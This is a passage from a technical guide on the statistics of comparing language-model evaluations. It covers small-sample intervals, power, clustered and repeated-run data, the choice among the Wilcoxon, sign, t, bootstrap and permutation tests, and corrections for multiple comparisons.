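The central limit theorem justifies the t-test's normal approximation only in large samples. To study small samples, Bowyer and colleagues simulated pass/fail results for 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and computed 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value in 95% of test sets. Even with 100 questions, the usual interval for one model's accuracy contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. When they compared two models on the same questions, the standard paired interval and the bootstrap interval were also too narrow in small samples.

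In the extreme case, two models pass and fail exactly the same questions. Every difference is then zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. In one of Arawjo's simulated scenarios, the true gap is 8 percentage points and all the disagreements favour the same model. In 19% of test sets with 20 questions, the models agree on every question, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 and misses the true gap.

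Significance tests of no difference seem more reliable than intervals based on the same approximation, although Bowyer and colleagues conclude that the two are equally unreliable. When the true gap is zero, an interval from 0 to 0 is correct and causes no false positive, even though the same interval would miss a true gap of 8 points. In Arawjo's simulations, the paired t-test on pass/fail scores rejected a true null hypothesis only 2.8% of the time on average, although the rate reached 8.3% in the worst setting. The approximation is more dangerous when a developer uses it to estimate how large the gap could be.

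Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a broad range of plausible accuracies and update it with the results. In their simulations, the share of these intervals that contained the true value was much closer to 95%. Arawjo prefers an older method, the Bonett-Price interval. In its worst setting, it contained the true difference 91.7% of the time, compared with 89.0% for Bowyer and colleagues' paired method, and it was much faster to compute.

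### Why small tests exaggerate

Low power also makes significant results misleading. With six articles, the Wilcoxon test is significant only if one system wins all six. If A is really better on 80% of articles, every significant result in its favour will show it winning 100%.

Card and colleagues illustrate this with two dialogue systems, A and B, where 65% of people prefer B. A survey of 100 people detects the preference more than 80% of the time, but a survey of 25 does so only about 30% of the time. In the smaller survey, at least 18 people (72%) have to choose B for an exact test to be significant, so every significant result in B's favour overstates the true 65%. If researchers publish only their significant results, readers will see mostly exaggerated ones.

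In 2020, Card and colleagues found that such studies were common in research on language. They looked at 41 papers from EMNLP 2019, a major conference, and collected 117 comparisons in which people had rated the outputs of a new system and its best competitor. In 69% of the comparisons, people rated 100 items or fewer. The most common design had three ratings per item. Simulations based on several large sets of ratings suggested that three ratings for each of 100 items usually give less than 80% power unless the true difference is at least a fifth of the whole scale.

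Automatic scores allowed larger test sets, but even these could be too small. Card and colleagues estimated that 2,000 sentences gave about 75% power to detect a gain of 1 point in BLEU, a word-overlap score for translations. MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, had 1,725 examples. At the accuracy of the best models at the time, a new model had to gain about 1.6 percentage points for the comparison to have 80% power, but papers that claimed an improvement reported an average gain of 0.6 points. The systems in these studies are long out of date, but the same arithmetic applies whenever two good systems have similar scores.

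Small pilot tests can mislead developers in the same way when they plan a larger test. In the earlier eight-article example, 27 of the 28 pairs of different articles had a positive combined difference. Using 27/28 as p in Noether's formula gives a sample size of 13 articles, but this assumes that an unusually lopsided sample is typical. It is safer to base the calculation on the smallest lead that would justify choosing A.

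Card and colleagues also warn against calculating a test's power afterwards from the observed difference, because this only restates the p-value. If the observed lead is exactly at the significance threshold and the true lead is the same size, a repeat of the test has about an even chance of exceeding the threshold. A result with p = 0.05 therefore always has an apparent power of about 50%, and a non-significant result always has less.

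### When 20 prompts show no significant difference

Suppose the developer tests A and B on 20 articles and gets a p-value of 0.4. This is only weak evidence that the systems perform equally well, because the test would often give a non-significant result even if there were a real difference. If Noether's p is 0.6, so that A is better on about 57% of articles, a test on 20 articles has a power of only about 12%. It would be non-significant about 88% of the time, compared with 95% if there were no difference, so a non-significant result hardly helps to distinguish the two cases. Even if A is better on 64% of articles, the test misses the difference about two times in three.

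In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a small language model sorted 120 customer-support tickets using eight prompts, and Arawjo treated each prompt's accuracy on all 120 as its true accuracy. He then repeatedly drew 20 tickets and compared every pair of prompts, using Bonett-Price intervals with a correction for the 28 comparisons. The method ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of the draws. With 80 tickets, it did so in 97%, although the prompt was just as bad in both cases. The 97% is probably inflated, since 80 tickets are two thirds of the set used to define the true accuracy.

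A confidence interval shows how large the difference between the systems could plausibly be. If A's average lead on the 20 articles is 1 ROUGE point and the standard deviation of D is 5 points, the t-test gives p = 0.38. The 95% interval for the true lead runs from -1.3 to 3.3 points, so A could be more than 3 points better or more than 1 point worse. To show that the systems are equally good for practical purposes, the developer would have to decide in advance the largest difference that counts as negligible and collect enough articles to rule out anything larger.

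## What if examples are related or outputs vary between runs?

The Wilcoxon test assumes that the paired differences are independent of each other. If a developer with only 30 questions rephrased each one ten ways and tested all 300 pairs, the differences would not be independent. The p-value would probably be much smaller than with the original 30 pairs, but it would be wrong.

Two differences are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. In the eight-article example, all 256 sign patterns were equally likely because each sign was like a separate coin toss. If two articles covered the same trial and A handled legal terms better than B, the signs of their differences would tend to agree, and the eight articles would provide less evidence than eight independent ones.

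Related examples are common in text evaluations. Miller points to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses 180 prompts, made by paraphrasing each of 30 questions about a model's behaviour six ways. A translation test may take 20 sentences from each document.

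Related scores are a problem for the test only if the differences between the two systems' scores are also related. Pairing removes the effect of difficulty that both systems share, but if system A is unusually good at sport, its lead will still be larger on every question about a football report.

### Counting 30 questions as 300

Suppose A wins on 18 of the 30 questions, with W+ = 310 out of a possible 465. Under the null hypothesis, W+ has a mean of 232.5 and a standard deviation of 48.6, so z = 1.59 and p = 0.11.

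Now suppose the ten paraphrases of a question always give the same difference. The 300 pairs then contain each of the 30 differences ten times. W+ is 30,190, compared with a mean of 22,575 and a standard deviation of 1,504, so z = 5.06 and p is about 0.0000004. The paraphrases add no information, but they increase z by a factor of about √10.

Real paraphrases agree less closely. If ρ is the correlation between the signed ranks of two paraphrases of the same question, and each question has m paraphrases, the true variance of the rank sum is larger than the test assumes by a factor of

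$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With ten paraphrases of each of 30 questions, a test at the 0.05 threshold behaves roughly like this:

| Correlation ρ | Independent pairs that the 300 are worth | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 81 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 40% |
| 1 | 30 | 54% |

Even a weak correlation triples the false positive rate. Miller found that allowing for the grouping made the standard error of the average score for Anthropic's models 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. It was 3.05 times as large on DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test, which has three or four. These ratios are for one model's scores. The ratio for the difference between two models could be smaller, since shared difficulty cancels, so the developer should compute it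 from D.

### Three ways to handle clusters

Statisticians call a group of related examples, such as paraphrases of the same question, a cluster. The simplest way to handle clusters is to average the differences within each one and run the ordinary Wilcoxon test on the averages. 30 questions then give 30 differences, however many paraphrases each question has.

Rosner, Glynn and Lee (2006), in *The Wilcoxon Signed Rank Test for Paired Comparisons of Clustered Data*, keep the individual differences but toss one coin per cluster. Their test ranks all 300 differences by size, puts the signs back, and adds up the signed ranks within each cluster c to get a sum S_c. Under the null hypothesis, each cluster's whole sum is as likely to be positive as negative. With N clusters there are 2ᴺ patterns, and for large N

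$$z = \frac{\sum_c S_c}{\sqrt{\sum_c S_c^2}}$$

is approximately normal. For the identical paraphrases, this gives z = 1.60 and p = 0.11, in line with the test on 30 questions.

In simulations, Rosner and his co-authors found that the large-sample version had an appropriate false positive rate with 20 or more clusters, and more power than the ordinary test on cluster averages. With fewer clusters, a program can compute the p-value by going through all the sign patterns. The smallest possible p-value then depends on the number of clusters, so a test on questions about five passages can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625, even with 100 questions per passage.

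When clusters differ in size, the result can also depend on whether each cluster or each example counts equally. Suppose a translation test has 50 short documents with two sentences each and 50 long ones with 20 sentences each. A leads by 1 point on every sentence of the short documents and trails by 1 point on every sentence of the long ones. The systems tie if every document counts equally, but B leads by 0.8 points if every sentence does. Statisticians call cluster size informative when the differences depend on it, as they do here.

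The test by Rosner and colleagues is not valid when cluster size is informative. Datta and Satten (2008), in *A signed-rank test for clustered data*, offer a test that is valid in this case. It averages the signed-rank statistic over all possible ways to draw one difference from each cluster, so every document counts equally, and a formula gives this average. They compared five signed-rank tests in a simulation with informative cluster sizes, and only theirs kept the correct false positive rate.

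*Wilcoxon Rank-Based Tests for Clustered Data with R Package clusrank* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2017) describes an R package that includes both tests. In simulations with 20 and 50 clusters of various sizes, where cluster size was unrelated to the differences, both tests had false positive rates between 4.1% and 5.7%. However, the simulated differences were symmetric under the null hypothesis. Clustered tests still assume symmetry, so they don't protect against the false positives that skewed differences cause.

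The same simulations show that paraphrasing can add little power. With 20 clusters, a small true difference and a correlation of 0.9 within clusters, the power was 14% with either two or ten pairs per cluster. Increasing the number of clusters to 50 raised the power to 29%. More pairs per cluster helped only when the correlation was low. With a correlation of 0.1, going from two pairs to ten raised the power from 20% to 47%.

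For a claim about averages, Miller recommends clustered standard errors. For paired differences his formula can be written as

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(D_i-\bar D)\Big)^2},$$

where n is the number of pairs. If the differences in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the mean, they add up before the squaring and increase the standard error. Dividing the mean difference by this standard error gives a z-score, with no need for symmetry. Like any large-sample method, it needs a reasonable number of clusters. Kaplan instead resamples whole questions, together with all their paraphrases, to see how much the average varies.

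### Two sources of variance

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a summariser can write a good summary of an article on Monday and a poor one on Tuesday. Wang separates this randomness from the randomness in the choice of questions. If x is a question, the variance of D is

$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \mathrm{Var}_x\big(E[D \mid x]\big) + E_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(D \mid x)\big].$$

The first term is how much A's expected lead varies from question to question. The second is how much D varies when both systems answer the same question again. If each system answers every question K times and the developer averages the scores, the second term shrinks by a factor of K and the first stays the same.

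On HumanEval, either pairing or averaging many answers per question lowers the gap needed for p < 0.05 from 11 percentage points to 8. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing removes the variance from question difficulty that the two models share, and averaging removes most of the noise in their answers. The remaining variance comes mostly from questions on which one model is better than the other.

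Wang found that in paired comparisons, variation between a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error due to questions was typically less than half of that due to answers, so answers accounted for more than 80% of the variance. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the standard error due to questions was about a sixth of that due to answers. Averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its single-answer value. Wang's analysis does not account for clusters of related questions, and the balance could differ for summaries, which are not simply right or wrong.

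The gain from repeating answers levels off. Suppose 200 questions have pass/fail scores, each system's chance of passing is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, and the two systems' chances have a correlation of 0.5, as in Miller's example. The question variance of D is then 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/3. The smallest true lead that a test of the mean detects with 80% power is:

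| Answers per question | Variance of D | Detectable lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.417 | 12.8 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 0.117 | 6.8 |
| unlimited | 0.083 | 5.7 |

New questions, if the developer can get them, are even better than more answers to the same questions. Ten answers to each of 200 questions take as much computation as one answer to each of 2,000, but a test on the 2,000 questions can detect a lead of 4.0 points.

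Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to remove the noise unless the developer plans to use the model at that temperature. If a model gets a true-or-false question right 60% of the time at normal temperature, it will get it right every time at zero, and it will always get a question wrong if its chance was 40%. If the chances of a correct answer were spread evenly between 0 and 1 at normal temperature, their variance across questions would triple at zero, from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang saw a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Answer noise was larger than question noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

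Averaging several grades of the same summary reduces the noise that an LLM judge adds. In Kaplan's experiments, most of the noise came from the model being tested, so extra questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

### Average first, then rank

If the developer runs both summarisers five times on 200 articles, it would be wrong to enter the results in the Wilcoxon test as 1,000 pairs. The five differences for an article form a cluster because they share A's expected lead on that article. Their correlation is the question variance divided by the total variance, which is 0.2 in the pass/fail example. With five runs, this correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, which raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 14%.

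The pairs would also be arbitrary, because A's third summary of an article is no more connected to B's third than to B's first. Matching them differently would change the ranks and the p-value. The average of A's five scores minus the average of B's five does not depend on the matching. If the two systems are exchangeable, swapping their labels reverses the sign of this difference without changing its distribution, so the distribution is symmetric about zero. The differences are also independent if the articles are independent. The test should therefore use one difference per prompt, calculated from each system's average score on that prompt.

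Both systems need the same number of runs. Suppose A and B are the same program, which scores 30 on nine runs out of ten and 0 on the tenth. If the developer averages many runs of A but uses a single run of B, A scores about 27 on every article, while B scores either 30 or 0. In a typical set of 100 articles, B scores about 3 points higher than A on 90 and about 27 points lower on 10. The mean difference is zero, but the Wilcoxon test gives z = 6 in B's favour.

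Averaging also removes many ties and zeros. Pass/fail differences have three possible values with one run and 11 with five. Differences between ratings from 1 to 5 have nine possible values with one run and 41 with five. The ranks then carry more information, and the normal approximation is usually better.

But averaging can also cause problems by making the differences skewed. Single pass/fail differences avoid this because they are symmetric whenever their mean is zero. Suppose that on 80% of the prompts A always passes and B passes four times in five, while on the other 20% A passes one time in five and B always passes. With one run, A alone passes on 16% of prompts and B alone on another 16%, so the test works properly. With many runs, the averaged differences settle near +0.2 on 80% of prompts and -0.8 on the rest, as in the earlier 80/20 example but on a smaller scale. With 100 prompts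 in those proportions, the test gives p = 0.008 in favor of A, although the two pass rates are equal. Averaging does reduce skewness caused by random failures on individual runs, so the developer should check the shape of the averaged differences rather than the original ones.

The average is also not always the right score. In one of Wang's examples, A solves every problem 10% of the time, while B always solves half the problems and never solves the others. B's average is 50% and A's is 10%. But if a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs, the models can keep trying, and A will eventually solve every problem while B will still solve only half. Likewise, if an editor picks the best of five summaries, the developer should use the score of the best summary in each set of five.

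### Prompts, training seeds or datasets?

The developer can compute one difference per prompt, per training run or per dataset, and each choice supports a different claim. Williams distinguishes fixed factors, the particular things a researcher wants to compare, from random factors, which the researcher samples to generalise beyond them. The sample size n should count independent draws of the random factor.

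| One difference for each | What stays fixed | The result generalises to |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated run | systems and prompts | new runs on the same prompts |
| Prompt | the two trained systems | new prompts of the same kind |
| Training run | training methods and test prompts | new systems trained by the same methods |
| Dataset | training methods | other datasets of a similar kind |

Testing over repeated runs is enough when the conclusion is meant to cover only the prompts tested, as with a published list of exam questions. Otherwise it omits the variance between prompts, and Wang criticises evaluations that base their error bars only on repeated runs.

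A test over prompts can show that one trained model beats another, but not that its training method is better. Training depends on a random seed, which sets the model's initial weights and often the order of the training examples. An unlucky seed can affect answers to many prompts at once, and adding prompts does not average this out. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. If the seed did not matter, about 5% of these comparisons would have had a p-value below 0.05. More than 5% did on Natural Questions, a question-answering test, and fewer did on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test.

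For comparing training methods, Williams considers it ideal to train both systems on each of several independent training sets and compute one difference per training set on a large common test set. The signed-rank test then needs at least six training sets for a two-sided p-value below 0.05. If the two methods' training runs share only a seed number, they aren't really paired, and the rank-sum test is more suitable.

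Researchers with little data often use cross-validation instead. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. The training sets overlap, so the results are correlated. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* shows that this raises the Wilcoxon test's false positive rate. Benavoli and colleagues describe a t-test that corrects for the overlap. In one of their examples, ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation give 100 differences between two classifiers, and the correction changes the t statistic from -12.3 to -3.5.

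*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends the Wilcoxon test for comparing two classifiers across datasets. Here n is the number of datasets, and repeated runs are used only to get a reliable score for each one. Demšar compared two versions of a decision-tree learning program on 14 datasets. One version set the minimum number of examples in a leaf (an end point of the tree) to zero, and the other tuned it to the data. The tuned version won on ten datasets, lost on two and tied on two. With the ranks of the ties split evenly, the rank sums were 93 and 12, which is significant at the 0.05 level.

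Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon test to the t-test for this purpose because a few unusual datasets can dominate an average, and there are usually too few datasets to check whether the differences are normally distributed. He also doubts that a gain of 2 points on one dataset means the same as 2 points on another. Using ranks reduces this problem but does not remove it, since ranking still requires comparing the sizes of gains across datasets.

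The result applies to other datasets only as far as the 14 datasets represent them, and researchers rarely choose datasets at random. Pooling the examples from several datasets would give a much larger n, but the result would then apply only to new examples from those same datasets.

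## Which test fits which question?

In an earlier example, A beats B by 1 ROUGE point on 80 of 100 articles and loses by 9 points on the other 20. The paired t-test favours B and the Wilcoxon test favours A, and both results are significant. The sign test, which only counts wins, also favours A, with a p-value of about one in a billion. All three calculations are correct, because B has the higher average and A wins more often. The developer has to decide which of these matters before choosing a test.

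### A difference in averages

The paired t-test is the standard choice for the claim that A has the higher average. The sign-flip permutation test on the mean addresses the same claim without using Student's curve. Fisher went through every sign pattern, but a computer can draw patterns at random:

1. Compute the mean of the paired differences, $\bar D$.
2. For each article, reverse the sign of D with probability one half. This is the same as swapping A's and B's scores.
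3. Compute the mean of the resulting differences.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 R times, for example 10,000, and let c be the number of these means that are at least as far from zero as $\bar D$.
5. The two-sided p-value is (c + 1)/(R + 1).

The added 1s count the real data as one of the patterns. *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT* (Riezler and Maxwell, 2005) uses this formula and calls the procedure approximate randomization. Lecture slides by Riezler and Hagmann use c/R instead, which can give a p-value of zero even though the observed pattern is always possible.

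In small samples, the sign-flip test and the t-test can give different results. In the eight-article example, one nearly empty summary by B raised the t-test's p-value from 0.022 to 0.15. The sign-flip p-value stayed at 0.039, because only the same ten sign patterns gave a mean at least as far from zero as the observed mean.

If the two systems are exchangeable, the sign-flip test keeps its false positive rate at any sample size. If they merely have equal averages, it is still approximately right in large samples, even when D is skewed. The randomly flipped means centre on zero and have a variance of

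$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i^2.$$

When the true mean of D is zero, the average of the squared differences estimates the variance of D. The flipped means therefore vary about as much as $\bar D$ would from one test set to another. Both distributions approach a normal curve as n grows, so comparing $\bar D$ with the flipped means is fair.

Flipping signs on ranks does not have this property, because W+ - W- averages zero over random flips but not necessarily over random test sets. Over test sets, its expected value is about $n^2(p - \frac12)$, where p is again P(D₁ + D₂ > 0), and skewness can push p away from one half even when the averages are equal. In the earlier example with 1-point wins on 80% of articles and 4-point losses on 20%, p is 0.64. With 100 articles, the expected value of W+ - W- is then about 1,400, while the flipped values have a mean of zero and a standard deviation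 of about 543.

The large-sample argument fails if the test set is too small to contain the rare failures. Suppose A is better by about 1 point on 98% of articles and worse by 49 on the other 2%, so the averages are equal. With 50 articles, 36% of test sets contain no failures, and any of these significance tests would then find A significantly better.

### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap imitates drawing new test sets by resampling the one the developer has:

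1. Draw n articles at random from the n test articles, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the difference between the two systems' scores on the drawn articles.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.

The middle 95% of the resampled differences form an approximate confidence interval for the true difference. To get a p-value, Riezler and Hagmann centre the resampled differences on zero by subtracting their average, then count how many are at least as far from zero as the observed difference.

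*Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Koehn, 2004) uses a simpler rule and declares a system better if it scores higher on at least 95% of the resampled test sets. Since either system could reach 95%, the rule would declare a winner between two equally good systems about 10% of the time. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level needs 97.5%.

The bootstrap rejects too often in small samples because it treats the test set as the whole population. It slightly underestimates the variance of D and doesn't account for the uncertainty in that estimate. For 20 normally distributed differences, these two errors raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 7%, which is also the rate in Arawjo's simulations with continuous scores. Therefore, a developer who only wants a p-value for a difference in averages has little reason to prefer the bootstrap to the t-test or the sign-flip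 test.

### Who wins more often

The sign test is the direct choice for testing whether A wins on more prompts than B. Its null hypothesis is that each system is equally likely to win on prompts where the scores differ. The test does not use the sizes of the differences, so skewness in them cannot cause false positives.

With pass/fail scores, A has the higher average exactly when it has more wins, so the exact McNemar test serves both claims.

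The exact test is conservative because its p-value can take only a few values. Arawjo recommends a variant, the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. In the earlier factual-error example, with 24 wins for A and 12 for B, it lowers the p-value from 0.065 to 0.047. In Arawjo's simulations, the mid-p test raised power from 28% to 33% and the average false positive rate from 1.0% to 1.9%. It does not guarantee a false positive rate below 5%, and the rate reached 7.7% in the worst setting.

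### A shift in symmetric differences

When the differences are roughly symmetric, the Wilcoxon test suits the claim that A typically scores higher than B, because the mean, median and pseudomedian then agree. It is most useful if the differences also have heavy tails. For example, two versions of one summariser might fail occasionally and equally often, but on different articles, which would produce large differences in both directions.

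Suppose D is normal with a standard deviation of 2 points on 90% of articles and 10 points on the rest. By the efficiency formula, the t-test then needs about 2.4 times as many articles as the Wilcoxon test to detect a small, uniform lead. If one version accounts for most of the failures, however, the differences are skewed, and the Wilcoxon test also produces the false positives described earlier.

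### One score for the whole test set

Some metrics do not average over examples. BLEU, the word-overlap score for translations, combines four precisions:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\!\left(1,\, e^{1-r/h}\right)\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of k-word sequences in the translations that also occur in the references, h is the total length of the translations, and r is that of the references. The first factor penalises translations that are too short. BLEU pools the counts from all sentences before computing each $p_k$, so long sentences carry more weight. Koehn points out that BLEU therefore differs from the mean of sentence scores, and that it works badly on single sentences because many have no matching four-word sequence and score zero.

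A Wilcoxon test on sentence scores can therefore contradict the corpus score that a paper reports. A simplified metric, the share of matching single words, is enough to show this:

| Sentences | Words in each translation | Matches in each, A | Matches in each, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 short | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 long | 80 | 40 | 48 |

A's average sentence score is 0.70 and B's is 0.60. The Wilcoxon test on the 30 differences gives p ≈ 0.0001 in A's favour. However, B has the higher corpus score, with 600 matches over all 1,000 words to A's 560.

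Resampling avoids the mismatch because the developer can recompute the corpus score for each resample. In the permutation test, the program swaps the two translations of each sentence with probability one half and computes both systems' scores on the shuffled sets. For the table above, this gives p = 0.16 for B's lead. In the bootstrap, the program draws sentences with replacement and keeps each pair of translations together. SacreBLEU, a standard program for computing BLEU, has offered both methods since version 2.0, according to *Statistical significance testing* (2020), a blog post on translation research.

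The same approach works for the F-score, which combines precision (the share of a system's answers that are correct) with recall (the share of correct answers that it finds). In *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, Yeh (2000) found that many common tests for such metrics miss real differences because they wrongly assume that the two systems' results are independent, and recommended randomization tests among the alternatives. But flipping labels is less clearly valid for the F-score than for a mean, because two systems can have the same F-score with different precision and recall, and shuffling their outputs mixes these differences together. The bootstrap keeps each system's outputs separate, so it is the more natural choice for a claim about the reported scores.

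Koehn tested the bootstrap on 30,000 sentences translated into English from Spanish and Danish. The Spanish system scored 2.0 BLEU points higher on the whole collection. He divided the sentences into 100 sets of 300, and the bootstrap found the Spanish system better at his 95% level in 65 of them. He took each set's sentences from across the collection because neighbouring sentences share a topic and a speaker. The Spanish system's score ranged from 21 to 37 on blocks of consecutive sentences, compared with 27 to 31 on the spread-out sets. An ordinary bootstrap on a consecutive block cannot detect this extra variation because it draws sentences as if they were independent.

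Riezler and Maxwell compared the two methods on variants of one translation system that they built to be essentially equal. They used NIST, a relative of BLEU that gives rarer word sequences more weight. Their p-values for five comparisons with the first variant were:

| Compared with variant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate randomization | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.079 | 0.028 |
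| Bootstrap | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.039 | 0.013 |

They concluded that the bootstrap is more prone to false positives. But each of their bootstrap p-values is about half the corresponding randomization p-value, probably because their bootstrap takes the absolute value of each resampled difference before centring. In practice, it therefore counts deviations in only one direction, whereas their randomization test counts both. Doubling the bootstrap p-values would remove nearly all of the gap. The bootstrap does reject somewhat too often in small samples, but these 2,000-sentence comparisons are not good evidence of that.

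### Why published advice conflicts

Dror and colleagues recommend a parametric test if the distribution of the test statistic is known. Otherwise they prefer resampling, and use tests such as Wilcoxon only when resampling would take too long. Resampling is now rarely too slow. For 10,000 prompts and 10,000 sign patterns, the sign-flip test needs about 100 million additions, which takes a laptop about a second. Skewness also distorts the Wilcoxon test most when the test set is large.

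They also object to using the t-test for BLEU and ROUGE, arguing that these scores are not means. That is true of corpus BLEU, but an average ROUGE score over 200 articles is a mean, so the central limit theorem applies. *Appendix* (Dror and Reichart, 2018), a table of recommended tests for each metric, likewise lists only resampling tests for ROUGE. It recommends the Wilcoxon test only for perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts a text, citing the large number of words a model can choose from. But resampling needs only each text's length and total log probability, so a large vocabulary adds no computation.

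Peyrard and colleagues prefer counting wins to comparing averages. They argue that anyone who trusts the average when the two conflict must believe that the better system scores lower on most examples. That belief would be odd if "better" meant one hidden quality that every example measures equally well, but it would not be odd for a newsroom that cares most about avoiding botched summaries.

They also warn against comparing the two systems' median scores. Suppose A scores 21, 22, 30, 31 and 32 on five articles, and B scores 23, 24, 25, 32 and 33. A's median is 30 and B's is 25, but B wins on four of the five articles. The sign test concerns the median of the differences, which is 1 point in B's favour here. This median can favour one system while the difference between the medians favours the other. In their data from real systems, ranking by median and ranking by number of wins gave different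 top systems in 41% of evaluations, while ranking by mean and ranking by median did so in 18%.

One of their objections is that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test does not always account properly for pairing. This confuses two tests with similar names. The paper they cite is about the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney procedure, which is the rank-sum test.

Peyrard and colleagues recommend the sign test for wins, and Urbano wants researchers to abandon the Wilcoxon test, mainly because it can give wrong results when used to test means. These positions are compatible because both imply that the p-value should concern the same quantity that the results table reports. The Wilcoxon test doesn't guarantee this for either averages or wins.

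The conflict between Urbano and Arawjo is harder to resolve, because Arawjo's package, evalstats, reports average differences but uses the Wilcoxon test by default for continuous scores and ratings. His reasons are that the test makes no parametric assumptions, is slightly more cautious in small samples, and is familiar. These reasons don't justify the choice if the differences are skewed. For the 100 articles at the start of this section, the package could print both a confidence interval showing that B has the higher average and a significant p-value in A's favour.

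Arawjo saw a similar problem with pass/fail scores. He rejected the Wilcoxon test for them partly because it disagreed with the package's interval about three times as often as the mid-p test did. The same reasoning favours the t-test or the sign-flip test for skewed numerical scores. In his simulations, both had about as much power as Wilcoxon, except that the sign-flip test had less power on ratings. It is still unclear how skewed the score differences usually are for generated text. If they are mostly symmetric, his default does little harm with fewer than 100 prompts.

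Williams prefers Bayesian analysis to any of these tests. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution describing what is plausible before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior, which describes what is plausible afterwards. For the true mean difference, he uses a prior that favours no particular value. The posterior is then a Student's t distribution centred on $\bar D$, with the usual standard error as its scale.

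The numbers are therefore the same as in the t-test. If A is ahead, the posterior probability that B is really better equals the one-sided p-value. With an average lead of 1 ROUGE point on 20 articles and a standard deviation of 5 points, the two-sided p-value is 0.38 and the probability that B is better is 0.19. People often misread a p-value as this kind of probability. The Bayesian number can be read that way, but only by someone who accepts the prior and the normal model for the differences.

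The larger change is that Williams tests whether the difference is big enough to matter, rather than whether it is exactly zero. He defines a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter, and declares a winner only if the probability of a lead beyond that range is at least 95%. His default range is a tenth of a standard deviation on either side of zero, or 0.5 points here. With 200 articles and the same lead, the t-test finds a significant difference (p = 0.005), but the probability that A leads by more than 0.5 points is only 92%, so his rule does not declare a winner.

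Williams gives a similar case with real classifiers. A specialised network and a language model each had to identify the natural sentence in pairs that mixed Danish and English. Only the network was right on 198 pairs, and only the language model was right on 159. McNemar's test gave p = 0.045, but the probability that the network was better by a practically important amount was only 57%.

For pass/fail scores, however, his range applies to each system's share of the disagreements, regardless of how often the systems disagree. If A alone passes on seven of 2,000 prompts and B alone passes on one, his rule gives a probability of about 97% that A is practically better, although the pass rates differ by 0.3 percentage points. Applying a range to the difference in pass rates would avoid this. The remaining dispute is over whether to test an exact null hypothesis at all, and it does not depend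 on whether the developer cares about averages or wins.

### Several systems or metrics

With m independent tests at the 0.05 level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^m,$$

which is 40% for ten tests and 64% for 20. Tests on the same prompts are not independent, so the actual chance is usually lower, but it still grows. Researchers often ignore the problem. Dror and colleagues found 110 papers at the 2017 ACL conference that used several datasets, and only three corrected for it.

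Like the Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.05/m, Holm's procedure keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, but it relaxes the threshold step by step:

1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Compare the lowest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m - 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That result and all later ones are not significant.

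Suppose the developer compares a new summariser with four competitors:

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Significant under Holm | Holm-adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | yes | 0.016 |
| 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | yes | 0.045 |
| 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | no | 0.060 |
| 0.040 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | no | 0.060 |

Bonferroni's method accepts only the first difference, and Holm's accepts two. The last p-value is below its own threshold, but Holm's procedure has already stopped. A program can compute Holm-adjusted p-values by multiplying the sorted p-values by 4, 3, 2 and 1, then raising any result that is lower than the previous adjusted value to match it. The developer can compare these adjusted p-values directly with 0.05.

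Holm's procedure keeps the chance of rejecting any true null hypothesis to at most 5%, however the tests are related. If k of the m null hypotheses are true, the procedure can reject at most m - k false ones before it reaches a true one, so the threshold at that point is at most 0.05/k. The chance that at least one of the k true hypotheses has a p-value that low is at most k × 0.05/k, or 5%.

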